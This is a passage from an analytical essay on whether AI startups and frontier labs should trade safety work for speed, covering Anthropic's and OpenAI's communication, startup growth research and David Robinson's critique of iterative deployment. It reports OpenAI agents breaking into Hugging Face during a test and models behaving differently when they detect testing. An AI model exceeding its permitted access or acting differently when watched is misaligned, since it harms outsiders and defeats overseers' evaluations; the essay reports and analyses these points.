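In the same month, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI after about a year, published an account of working there. He wrote that many people at the company worked on safety, more than its critics' accounts might suggest. They focused more on practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm, prompt injection and help with biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as an AI system seeking power. He said that most of this work went unpublished and that OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there".

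French-Owen had worked on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and not on a safety team, so he could judge the amount of safety work better than its quality. He remembered the company fondly and his account is mostly favorable, which makes his criticism of its publishing habits believable. By his estimate OpenAI grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 employees while he was there, and it was still not publishing most of its safety work. Hiring more people evidently does not get the work published if nobody has the job of preparing it for outsiders.

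Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. One outside critic counted only about five papers from its large safety team in 2024, even though its co-founders had said in interviews that the company published its safety research. Another observer had heard that Anthropic had too few people with the knowledge and judgment to decide what was safe to release. Much of the work was probably fine to publish, but someone busy had to check it first. Some safety research needs that check, because a paper on how to get past a model's safeguards can help an attacker, and a method for understanding models can help a competitor build stronger ones. The critic's other explanation was that Anthropic withheld whatever gave it a commercial advantage. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason contributed, which made the shortage of papers harder to excuse.

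### The cost of a vague message

A company can also save time by making general statements and leaving people to infer the details. Anthropic's early history shows how serious the consequences can become.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a company devoted to AI safety. It published little about its overall strategy in its first two years. People who followed AI safety wanted to know which dangers it considered most serious, what evidence would change its approach, and what it would do if it built an AI system as capable as a person. They also asked whether it would stop competing and help another careful developer that was closer to building one. One of them complained that Anthropic had engaged with these questions less than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the other leading developers.

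*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, explained why the company expected rapid AI progress, why it thought safety researchers needed access to the most capable models, and how its plans would differ depending on whether safety turned out to be easy, hard or nearly impossible. It also said that Anthropic generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

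Some people had already understood Anthropic to be promising more than that. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in the company, believed it had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed the subject with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in October 2022 and came away thinking that the company would build leading models for safety research but release only second-best ones, to avoid speeding up the race. Anthropic's early actions fitted this impression, since it held back an early version of Claude in 2022 and its first public models were weaker than OpenAI's best.

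In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised higher test scores than those of its rivals' leading models. People who had believed in the policy accused the company of breaking a promise. Some employees replied that the policy had never been an explicit commitment, although it might have described the company's priorities a few years earlier.

Anthropic's defenders thought the critics had made far too much of one sentence in a long document. They argued that "we do not wish to" expresses a preference, and that most people expect a company's plans to change. They also doubted that the critics spoke for the public, because most people who paid close attention to Anthropic were customers who mainly wanted better models.

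The critics answered that they were relying on much more than one sentence. They said several people had formed the same belief over several years, partly from talking with employees and with Amodei himself, and that the misunderstanding had always favored Anthropic. It could have attracted staff and investors who would otherwise have stayed away. One critic said the explanation could be anything from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to deliberate deception, and argued that even careless communication was serious when a company was raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

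The defenders are right that the sentence in *Core Views* expresses a wish and concerns publishing research, and that it doesn't promise anything about which models Anthropic would release. The private conversations are harder to dismiss, because Moskovitz and Branwen reached similar conclusions, but nobody has published a recording or written commitment that would settle what Amodei told them. Deliberate deception is therefore unproven, but it is fairly clear that Anthropic failed to correct a widespread misunderstanding that was useful to it.

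Anthropic lost trust as a result. Critics began to ask why they should believe its other commitments, including its safety framework, if the company could later describe an apparent promise as a passing intention. Anyone who had taken a job there because of the supposed policy had a stronger complaint, since they could not get the time back. One participant in the dispute suggested an easy remedy. A company could state its current policy, say that the policy may change and promise to announce any change. If Anthropic had published two sentences like that in 2022, Moskovitz and Branwen would have known what they could rely on.

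### The cost of a blunt message

Mechanize took the opposite approach when it launched in April 2025. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, had worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. They announced that Mechanize would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI systems, with the goal of automating the whole economy. They described the market as the wages people earn worldwide, about $60 trillion a year.

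The announcement drew a great deal of attention to the small company, much of it hostile. Some people objected to the idea of replacing every worker. Others, who knew the founders from discussions of AI risk, feared that Mechanize would speed up the development of dangerous systems. One critic asked the founders to explain in detail why their plan was low-risk and good for the world, and suggested a public debate.

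Another participant questioned what more the founders could say, since they had been publishing and arguing about their views for years. Two of the founders had recently said on a podcast that they expected AI as capable as people to take decades, and one estimated 30 to 40 years. Their critics mostly expected it much sooner. More explanation probably would not have settled the disagreement, because it was about the facts.

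An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought the two companies were basically different because Anthropic's founders had said they wanted to make AI go well for humanity, whereas Mechanize had made almost no such claim. Mechanize therefore had little reputation for safety to lose. Because it was blunt, critics had something definite to oppose and prospective employees knew what they would be working toward. Anthropic's vagueness had postponed the argument for more than a year, and by then people had already made decisions based on what they thought the company meant.

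Being blunt about a goal is only a small part of communication work. A company can announce that it intends to automate all jobs without explaining how it secures its systems or what happens when one fails. It is also easier for a founder to be blunt about a goal that attracts investors and engineers than to admit that the company's email assistant leaks mail, which draws attention but brings no similar reward.

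### What a small company can reasonably leave out

A startup with four employees can skip much communication without harming anyone. It does not have to answer every critic, publish a philosophy of AI or turn each internal test into a research paper. It should often withhold details of a security flaw until it has fixed it. Red Queen Bio has an even better reason to keep some things private, because a list of the biological threats it considers most serious could help the people it hopes to stop.

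Other omissions take away someone's chance to avoid harm. Suppose the email assistant leaks messages from 500 people, and thieves can use them to steal an average of $100 from each. Warning everyone would take an engineer one day and cost about $1,200. If half of them act in time, they save $25,000 in total. The startup receives none of that money, and the warning may lose it customers or lead to a lawsuit. Silence could easily be cheaper for the company, even though it costs everyone else far more.

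Customers need to know before anything goes wrong which parts of a product the startup has not tested, so that they can keep private mail away from those parts or choose another product. A startup can write "We have not tested this for prompt injection" in a minute. A frontier developer has much less excuse for withholding the results of dangerous-capability tests when it releases a model, because other companies will build on the model at once and the developer has the staff to write a summary. Employees and investors need to hear when a company abandons a policy that led them to join or invest.

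Outsiders need answers to Samin's questions about AI access to Red Queen Bio's equipment. An ordinary person could do little with the answers, but a regulator, a funder or a neighboring laboratory could use them to ask for better controls. The company could meet most of that need without publishing anything sensitive. It could state in a paragraph which systems may operate the equipment and who must approve each experiment, then let an independent biosafety inspector visit the laboratory to confirm it.

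## The view that a startup must be fast to survive

Most failed startups run out of money before enough people want their product, without ever causing a disaster. Founders and investors who defend speed think running out of money is the danger a young company should worry about most. In their view, a startup that spends months on safety work may never have the customers that work is meant to protect.

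Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, made the best-known version of this argument in *Startup = Growth* (2012). He argued that a company built to grow fast faces far more competition than an ordinary business. A barber competes only with local barbers, but a search engine company competes with the whole world. An idea that can reach so many people attracts rivals, and Graham warned founders, "If you have such an idea and don't grow fast enough, competitors will." He thought slow growth was most dangerous in businesses with network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each customer as others join.

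Small differences in growth rates also compound. In Graham's example, a company earning $1,000 a month will earn $7,900 a month after four years if it grows by 1% a week, and $25 million a month if it grows by 5%.

AI may have raised the growth rate expected of startups. Graham considered growth of 5% to 7% a week good for a company in Y Combinator's program, and 10% exceptional. In March 2025, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said its whole current group of startups was growing 10% a week. He was advertising companies he had invested in, but if he was right, a startup growing 5% a week would have looked slow beside others seeking money from the same investors.

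LinkedIn co-founder and venture investor Reid Hoffman calls his version "blitzscaling". He told Fortune (2018) that it meant putting speed ahead of efficiency despite uncertainty, which involves taking risks and spending capital inefficiently. According to the highlights from Hoffman's book in Njoo's *Blitzscaling*, the justification is that moving too slowly carries even greater risk and cost. Hoffman also thought fast-growing companies could spread useful technology sooner, and strategy+business' *The Blitzscaling Basics* gives precision medicine and smart power grids as examples.

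Large companies are a particular threat to application startups. The firm that runs a customer's mailbox could add its own email assistant and immediately offer it to millions of people. A startup with many loyal users might survive this, or persuade the larger firm to buy it. Graham argued that big companies pay well for fast-growing startups partly because they fear them, but they have little reason to fear one that is still testing its first product.

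Hoffman does not mention skipping safety work in his definition of blitzscaling. Hiring too many salespeople wastes money that investors agreed to risk, but skipping security tests also puts customers at risk. Founders who use blitzscaling to justify skipping those tests still need to argue that the time saved is worth the added danger.

### How much risk a hurried company can accept

Graham calculated that a 1% chance of earning $100 million from a startup is worth $1 million on average. Starting one can therefore be a reasonable bet even for a founder who expects to fail.

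Suppose the ten-person email company has a 4% chance of becoming worth $500 million and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is $20 million. Skipping safety work lets it launch two months earlier, which raises its chance of success to 5% and its expected value to $25 million. But haste also adds a chance of an accident that ends the company. If that added chance is 20%, the expected value falls to 80% of $25 million, which is $20 million again. Hurrying is therefore rational for the company itself if the added chance is below 20%.

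This threshold is one minus the ratio of the careful company's chance of success to the hurried company's. It therefore depends on how much speed raises the chance of success relative to what it was, and the $500 million doesn't affect it.

| Chance of success if careful | Chance of success if hurried | Added risk of a fatal accident at which hurrying stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.2% | 5% |
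| 4% | 4.5% | 11% |
| 4% | 5% | 20% |
| 4% | 6% | 33% |
| 20% | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 51% | 2% |

In three of these cases, speed adds one percentage point to a startup's chance of success, but that gain justifies far more risk when the company will probably fail anyway. A startup with a 4% chance of success has little to lose. If its chance rises to 50%, the same gain justifies only a 2% risk. A founder who learned to hurry in the first year should therefore become more careful as the company's prospects improve, even if the founder cares only about the company.

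The threshold also depends on what an accident would destroy. If an accident halved the company's value instead of ending it, the company could accept up to a 40% risk. If the company could sell its technology for $10 million when it didn't succeed, but a fatal accident would rule out that sale, the threshold falls to 14%. Founders may be more cautious, because $10 million would change their lives almost as much as a far larger sum. If they regard the $500 million outcome as only ten times as good as the $10 million sale, they should accept at most a 6% risk. Their investors would still accept 14%, because they have money in many companies.

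Rushing can also become a habit. If a company rushes five releases, each with a 5% chance of ending the company, the combined risk is 23%. That is above the original threshold if the five head starts together raise the chance of success by only one percentage point.

As with the cost in cash, a little testing is easier to justify than a lot. Two weeks of tests on the most dangerous feature, forwarding mail, would take about a quarter of the two months. If that delay loses a quarter of the benefit of speed, the chance of success falls from 5% to 4.75%. The tests are worth doing if they remove more than a 5% chance of a fatal accident. The remaining six weeks would reduce the chance of success from 4.75% to 4%, so they would have to remove another 16% chance of a fatal accident to be worth doing.

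All these thresholds include only the company's losses, not the harm an accident would do to people. They also assume that a two-month head start greatly improves a startup's chance of success. If it raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the threshold in the original example drops to about 2%.

### Why an early lead might last

A first-mover advantage is the lasting benefit a company gets from entering a market before its rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) identifies several possible sources of this advantage in AI.

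One is data. Customers correct the email assistant's replies, the company uses the corrections to improve the assistant, and the better product attracts more customers. Unusual requests are especially valuable because the company would struggle to invent them for its own tests.

Switching costs are another reason for a startup to be fast. After six months, an assistant may have learned which customers get refunds, how its owner writes and when to stay silent. A rival's assistant would have to learn this from scratch. Customers may also have connected the first product to their calendars and sales records, so they would put up with some faults before leaving.

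A frontier developer whose models are good at programming can use them to build the next model faster. The cost of training leading models is also rising so quickly that a market of a given size can support fewer developers, and one that falls behind may never get the money to catch up.

These advantages vary in strength. Choi and colleagues cite work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that data helps less when rivals can get it too or when more of it soon stops improving a model much. Suppose every tenfold increase in corrections halves an assistant's error rate. A company with 10,000 corrections makes mistakes in 2% of replies, while a later rival with 1,000 makes them in 4%. When both have 100 times as many corrections, their error rates are 0.5% and 1%. The early company still has ten times the data, but its lead in accuracy has shrunk from two percentage points to half a point,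 which many customers would not notice.

Application startups also share their most important source of improvement, the models they rent from frontier developers. When a developer releases a better model, the early company and its rivals can all rent it on the same day. The early company's year of corrections to the old model may then be worth much less.

Older theories also give reasons for and against moving first. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) reviewed arguments that customers stick with the first product that works and judge others against it, and that the first company can secure scarce suppliers. But a later company can copy the technology at lower cost, notice that customers want something different, or adopt a new technology while the first company is still attached to the old one. Early success helps a startup recruit, but the paper also cited a theory that late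 entrants can hire more productive workers.

### Whether pioneers win

Golder and Tellis tested the theories on about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier studies had found that pioneers held roughly 30% of their markets, but those studies used databases that left out failed companies and relied on companies' own reports of whether they had been pioneers. In one database, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

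To avoid these problems, Golder and Tellis searched for articles and books written when each product was new. They defined the pioneer as the first company to sell the product, and identified it in 36 of the 50 markets. They also looked at "early leaders", the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Brand later left the market | 47% | 8% |
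| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneers. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM, which entered in 1981, led the market by the time of the study. About 30 manufacturers were already selling copiers when Xerox, often thought of as the pioneer of office copying, entered the market. Half of the pioneers of products introduced after the Second World War lost the lead within about five years.

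Golder and Tellis attributed the early leaders' success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it. This counts against the belief that a company has to be first, but it fits Hoffman's theory quite well. He says in Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* that what matters is "Not first mover, but first to scale."

The comparison is partly unfair to pioneers. Golder and Tellis selected pioneers only for being first, but they selected early leaders for having already won the largest share of a growing market, so those leaders were likely to do better later. The results show that being first rarely secures a market for long, but not that a company improves its chances by waiting.

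The study also measured market share instead of profit, and a pioneer may have made plenty of money before losing its market. Golder and Tellis suggested that companies might rationally rush for a small chance of a very large reward, which is Graham's argument about expected value. The markets they studied included soap, tires and dishwashers, where products changed far more slowly than AI models do. Even after the war, early leaders arrived an average of five years after pioneers. The study can't settle whether the email company should launch in March or May, because a two-month delay is so much shorter than that.

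### Growing too early

Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale*, studied when startups begin "scaling", which they defined as committing resources to a business idea and expanding its customer base. Scaling early makes it harder for a rival to copy the idea and take the market, but it also commits the company to an idea that may be wrong.

Lee and Kim dated the start of scaling by a startup's first job postings for managers and salespeople, whom startups usually hire when they begin to scale. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they analyzed 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010. Startups that began scaling within six to 12 months of founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. If 30 in 100 similar startups would otherwise have failed, 36 to 42 would fail after scaling that early. Lee and Kim found no evidence that early scalers were more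 likely to succeed through a sale or an IPO, which might have made up for the extra failures.

The lack of that benefit matters more to the survival argument than the failures do, because venture funds plan for many failures. But a successful sale can bring in $50 million or $5 billion, so counting successful exits could miss an increase in the few very large ones that funds depend on.

The link between early scaling and failure was strongest for platform companies, which connect groups such as drivers and passengers, even though network effects should make early growth most valuable for them. Lee acknowledged that speed could still be worthwhile where only a near-monopoly can hold off competitors, but doubted that many businesses were like that. He also pointed out that Uber and DoorDash took more than ten years to become profitable and had grown when venture capital was cheap.

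As a student, Lee followed his investors' advice to move fast and outpace competitors, and he blamed that advice for his startup's failure. This experience may have made him more receptive to evidence against haste, but it can't explain a pattern in millions of job postings.

Other explanations are possible. Founders who overestimate their product may hire salespeople early and also fail more often, in which case delaying the hires would not save them. A startup close to failure may hire a salesperson in a last attempt to find revenue. Hiring also differs from launching, since a company could release an untested product without employing any salespeople. The study is good evidence against expanding before customers clearly want the product, but only indirect evidence about cutting safety work.

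### Learning early

In a list of advice for startups, Graham (2009) gave a reason to launch fast that has little to do with beating competitors: "Launching teaches you what you should have been building." A team that spends two years perfecting an email assistant may discover on launch day that customers wanted help with their calendars.

Experiments on users help a startup learn faster. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and others another, then compares the results. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) followed 35,000 startups worldwide from 2015 to 2018, using weekly data on their websites and records of when they adopted A/B testing tools. Fewer than one in five used the tools. Those that did had about 11% more page views and introduced new products at a 9% to 18% higher rate.

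*Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, the version that Koning, Hasan and Chatterji published in 2022, reports a much larger benefit, with performance improving by 30% to 100% after a year of A/B testing. Both versions found a benefit, but the difference between their estimates is a reason not to rely on any exact figure. Startups may also adopt A/B testing tools when they hire better managers or become more ambitious, and either change could improve performance by itself. The researchers tried to account for this, but they did not assign the tools to startups at random.

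In the 2019 version, younger startups that used testing were more likely to reach a point where nobody visited their websites. Koning and colleagues interpreted this as failing faster, which can be good if it frees founders to try a better idea. Counting only survival would make testing look harmful.

An A/B test helps a company improve only what it measures. The email company could use one to learn which greeting brings more customers back, but it wouldn't learn whether the assistant occasionally sends private mail to a stranger unless someone noticed and recorded it. A founder who wants to learn about safety has to look for accidents separately.

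The email company can find out early whether anyone wants its product without taking on many customers. Suppose it invites 1% of the customers it eventually hopes to serve, so the assistant handles 100 messages a day instead of 10,000. If the assistant makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 messages, it makes one every ten days instead of ten every day. The company can also require customers to approve each reply before the assistant sends it. The founders can then test the product further while few people are exposed to its mistakes.

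Koning and colleagues described how a company can use A/B testing to try an incomplete product on a small group while almost everyone else keeps the usual version. Lee also recommended experiments, and found that startups that scaled early were far less likely to run A/B tests. Much of the research that supports moving quickly is about learning quickly, which a company can do with a few dozen customers.

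Fundraising makes this approach harder, because a startup that keeps its product small may learn a great deal and still fail to raise its next round. Graham later added to the pressure in *Startup = Growth*, where he told founders to choose a weekly growth rate and judge almost every decision by whether it helped them reach it. He allowed for work that would help growth later, such as hiring a programmer, but only as much as necessary. By that standard, a founder would postpone any test whose main benefit is preventing an accident.

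Graham thought that if profitable startups grew more slowly on their own revenue, it might be slightly dangerous but probably wouldn't kill them. The survival argument is therefore strongest for a company that is losing money and needs investors soon. It gives a profitable company little reason to call every delay a threat to its existence.

### Evidence from AI markets

Epoch AI found that the lead in AI capabilities passed from one developer to another 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

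Rivals repeatedly caught up with the leader and passed it, which suggests that being first gave no company a decisive advantage. A developer that spent an extra two months on safety could therefore still hope to lead later.

A hurried developer could draw the opposite conclusion. If a lead lasts seven weeks, a model delayed by two months may miss the whole period in which it would have been the best available. The developer would miss the publicity and new customers that come with first place, and release a model that was already behind. Companies may also have kept overtaking one another only because all of them were hurrying.

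The count measures capabilities, not customers or profits, so it cannot show which conclusion is right. If most customers stayed with their existing supplier each time the lead changed, switching costs were high and early customers were valuable. If they moved to each new leader, early customers were worth less, but every delay lost sales. Telling these cases apart would require records of how customers moved after each release.

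An application startup such as the email company can keep its customers and switch models whenever a new developer takes the lead. But it has to repeat its safety tests after each switch, and a founder who switches every seven weeks will be tempted to skip them.

### Whether care slows a company down

The view that a startup must be fast to survive assumes that working carefully takes more time. Many software engineers disagree, and their best evidence comes from DORA, a research program at Google that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. DORA measures how quickly and how often teams deliver changes, how many of those changes fail, and how quickly the teams recover. It has repeatedly found that the best teams are both fast and reliable. These teams release small changes that are easy to check, run automatic tests on each one, and can quickly return to an earlier version.

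AI has complicated this finding. In its 2024 report, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 1.5% fall in the speed of delivery and a 7.2% fall in its stability. Its 2025 report, based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers, found that greater use of AI was now associated with faster delivery, but still with less stability. DORA described AI as amplifying an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses. A team that uses AI to write more code releases more mistakes unless it has good tests to catch them.

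Small AI companies often use AI to write their products as well as to run them. Four people can now produce code that once took a much larger team, but they can't read it all carefully. This makes automated tests more valuable, although it has also become easier to launch without them.

DORA's surveys rely on what people report about their own teams, and they cover companies of every size. They also measure a narrow kind of reliability. A release counts as a failure if the team has to repair it urgently, so an assistant that leaks mail without anyone noticing would look stable. Restoring an earlier version of the software would not undo the leak.

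A startup also has to recover the time it spends on good engineering before its money runs out. Suppose automatic tests and a way to undo releases take the email company six weeks of one engineer's time. They then save each of its ten employees two hours a week, which adds up to half of one person's working week, so the company recovers the time in 12 weeks. The work is clearly worthwhile with 18 months of runway, but with two months left, the company would run out of cash before it got the time back.

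Other safety work, such as testing the assistant with malicious emails or reading 3,000 of its replies, does not help the team write the next feature faster. The founders have to justify this work by the accidents it prevents, however good their engineering is.

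## The view that early release and a leading position make AI safer

Some AI developers claim that moving fast can make AI safer, whereas founders who hurry to survive usually admit that they are taking a risk. OpenAI argues that releasing a system early lets the company find its failures while they are still minor. Anthropic argues that a careful company can do more for safety among the leaders than behind them. People often merge the two arguments, but a company could accept either one alone. It could train leading models without releasing them, or release modest models early without trying to lead.

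### What a company learns from real use

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, meaning it releases systems in steps and strengthens safeguards as problems appear. Altman gave the reasons in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. He argued that OpenAI would learn by running increasingly powerful systems in the real world, and that gradual change would give people and governments time to understand the technology and write rules for it.

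Real use can reveal flaws that tests miss. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations. A team that reads 3,000 test conversations has about a 3% chance of seeing the flaw. If 10,000 early users each have ten conversations a week, it will occur about once a week, and someone may report it. If the company takes four weeks to notice and fix it, about four people will have received the bad advice. After a launch to ten million people with the same rate of use, about 4,000 would have received it. Early release is therefore safer than a sudden large one if the company starts small, keeps watch and stops to make repairs, but a company that releases early to everyone loses most of this benefit.

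Society's adjustment is harder to measure. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and lifted the ban in May. The early release gave them a chance to work out how a chatbot would affect homework while the model behind it was still fairly weak. But small steps help people adapt only if they come slowly enough. The schools took four months to change their policy, and the lead in AI capabilities has recently changed hands about every seven weeks.

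Altman also thought there was a case for building stronger systems soon. If developers wait while computer chips become cheaper and more plentiful, someone may later use them all at once and produce a sudden jump in AI ability. Building now would use up that spare capacity, which AI researchers call a hardware overhang. Critics reply that this reasoning assumes someone will build AGI anyway, although governments could forbid it. Popular early products have also encouraged companies to buy more chips, which adds to the capacity that building early was meant to use up.

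The case for iterative deployment depends on failures being small enough to learn from. The company has to notice a failure, undo the damage and fix the cause before the failure happens again on a larger scale. It can do this after a rude reply, but it cannot undo the damage if its model helps someone make a dangerous virus, and it cannot recall the model's weights once it has published them. Altman accepted a limit of this kind when he wrote that the balance between the benefits and dangers of release could shift, and that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly.

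### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026 after three and a half years, believes the company now needs a different method. He explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

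Robinson described iterative deployment as trial and error, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his complaint that it "guarantees periodic failures". That is true almost by definition, since learning from errors requires making some. His more serious objection is that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

A company can learn from every failure and still do more damage with each new model. This would happen if each model failed half as often as the one before, but each failure did ten times as much harm because the model could do more. If the first model causes 100 failures at $1,000 each, the harm is $100,000. The second causes 50 at $10,000 each, or $500,000. The third causes 25 at $100,000 each, or $2.5 million, which is 25 times the harm of the first model from a quarter as many failures.

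Robinson's main example was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, broke in during a cybersecurity test. Iterative deployment assumes that outsiders first face a risk at release, but here the test itself harmed an outsider. A company that delays a release to test its agents for longer may therefore protect nobody unless it also secures the test environment.

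In an interview that NPR transcribed for WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson, though critical of OpenAI, said iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots. A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it, so the person is a last safeguard, whereas an agent can act before anyone has read what it plans to do.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have several layers of protection and plan slowly. In the interview, he described a tired aircraft mechanic who checks the wrong box, but the plane doesn't crash because other safeguards catch the mistake. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100, and their failures are unrelated, all three miss only one in a million. But if one action in 1,000 exploits a weakness they share, about 1,000 times as many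 get past all three. AI companies may struggle to keep the failures unrelated, since a model that recognizes a test could behave well in front of every safeguard.

Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* proposes two changes. AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and before they build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

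OpenAI's defenders can also draw on the comparison with aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that industries like aviation learned about safety from disasters that killed thousands of people. Flying became safe partly through trial and error, which was possible because each crash was limited and investigators could study the wreckage. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown. People also could not apply the lessons of such an accident if they never recovered from it.

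His warning was also more conditional than some reports made it sound. The Indian Express quotes him as writing, "The time for trial and error is over". Asianet Newsable printed a fuller version, in which the sentence begins "If this is the situation, then" and follows a passage about how companies may lose the chance to learn from their mistakes. He told NPR that he thought loss of control, his greatest worry, was still a little way off. Today's failures may therefore still be recoverable, but a company that waits for proof that failures have become unrecoverable will act too late.

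Robinson's warning that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them, and may behave differently afterwards, supports both sides. If he is right, a company can learn how a model really behaves only by letting people use it, as OpenAI argues, but the company also knows less about the model when it releases it. A small release is still sensible for a chatbot that drafts letters, but if an agent can break into networks, not knowing how it will behave is a reason not to release it.

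OpenAI did not accept that it was careless. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. A spokesperson also said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI did pause some work in 2026, which supports that claim. But pausing after an incident is still trial and error, and Robinson was asking for protection that works before the first serious mistake. He said he should have stayed to fight for that change, but thought it nearly impossible at the company's pace.

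### Why a careful company might want to lead

Anthropic's argument starts from the belief that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not a careful one takes part. *Core Views on AI Safety* explained that safety researchers need access to the strongest models because some dangerous behavior may appear only in them, and methods that control weaker models may fail on stronger ones. Training strong models costs more than donors are likely to give, so the company needs investors and paying customers. Commercial success then gives it influence, because rivals have a reason to match safety practices that buyers like, and lawmakers listen to people who know the technology at first hand. Supporters hope this will lead to what they call a "race to the top."

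This view is right only if the company's influence reduces risk more than the extra competition increases it. Another strong developer attracts money and talent to the field and gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which leaves less time for safety research. Nobody has measured either effect, but if the company's influence cut the chance of a disaster by a tenth, the hurry would have to raise that chance by less than about 11% for the overall risk to fall, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1.

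Supporters tend to think the added speed is small. One of Anthropic's early investors argued that the founders could easily have raised the same money from ordinary venture capitalists, so his refusal would not have slowed them, and he could spend his profits on AI safety. He conceded that critics had a fair point about his investing in something he feared. Another person had declined to invest, partly to avoid signaling approval of Anthropic's plans. The investor may well have been right that withholding his own money would not have slowed the company, but every other investor could have made the same argument, and together they funded it.

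Another argument, made by a defender of Anthropic, is that if everyone who worries about AI avoids the leading developers, the people who worry least will build the most capable models. The defender thought this mattered more than a small delay. One critic replied that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI twice, first by scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then by founding a competitor, and that nothing they had done for safety since could make up for the lost time. The two disagree mainly about how valuable an extra year is. The further someone thinks researchers are from being able to control advanced AI, the more influence that person will give up to gain a year.

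There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals, but it is mixed. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024. This order is consistent with rivals copying a careful leader, but the British government had also asked developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In September 2026, Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, which is another sign of Anthropic's standing among its rivals.

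Anthropic's influence on laws has drawn more criticism. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ban on state regulation of AI, which other developers might have welcomed. He also wanted regulation to be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". One critic objected that this ruled out almost any law requiring a company to make its models safer. The critic read Amodei as asking for weaker rules than those in an already weakened California bill that Anthropic had earlier claimed to support. A company with commercial interests can use its standing to limit regulation as well as to strengthen it.

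The research part of the argument holds only if other developers can use what Anthropic learns, because safety research that stays inside the company can at best make its own models safer. The complaint that Anthropic published few papers in 2024 therefore matters here. The argument also fails if Anthropic starts behaving like its rivals when caution becomes expensive. It held back a model in 2022, when it had little revenue to lose. Its safety framework was supposed to settle in advance what it would do when more revenue was at stake.

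### Safety rules as early versions of a product

Software companies often release a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that they improve as customers use it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared the safety frameworks of the time to such products. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

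Karnofsky explained why AI companies could not simply copy the nuclear industry, two years before Robinson urged them to learn from it. American nuclear regulators calculate the probability of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core. The makers of a new drug test it against health effects they have chosen in advance. But someone worried that AI might help people make biological weapons had to ask which steps AI could help with, for which weapons and for whom, with no past cases or statistics to consult. Karnofsky thought mature methods could take decades, and that companies should start with rough rules and improve them.

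The companies also presented their frameworks as provisional. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory, OpenAI labeled its framework "Beta", and Anthropic described its commitments as "our current best guess". Karnofsky suggested that critics focus less on missing rigor and more on how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they resolved the open questions. By that standard the companies were not doing very well, since few had published revisions and many had no framework. He also warned that governments would find it much harder to keep revising their rules, because every change to a law means a new political fight. He suggested laws that require features such as outside audits but leave the details to the companies.

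His comparison works well for the technical parts of a framework, since a company that learns its test for biological knowledge is too easy should replace it. A promise is different, because people rely on it most when keeping it has become inconvenient. Judging a company by how often it revises its rules also doesn't show whether the changes improved or weakened them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a promise to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite built around published plans for safety work and reports on risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

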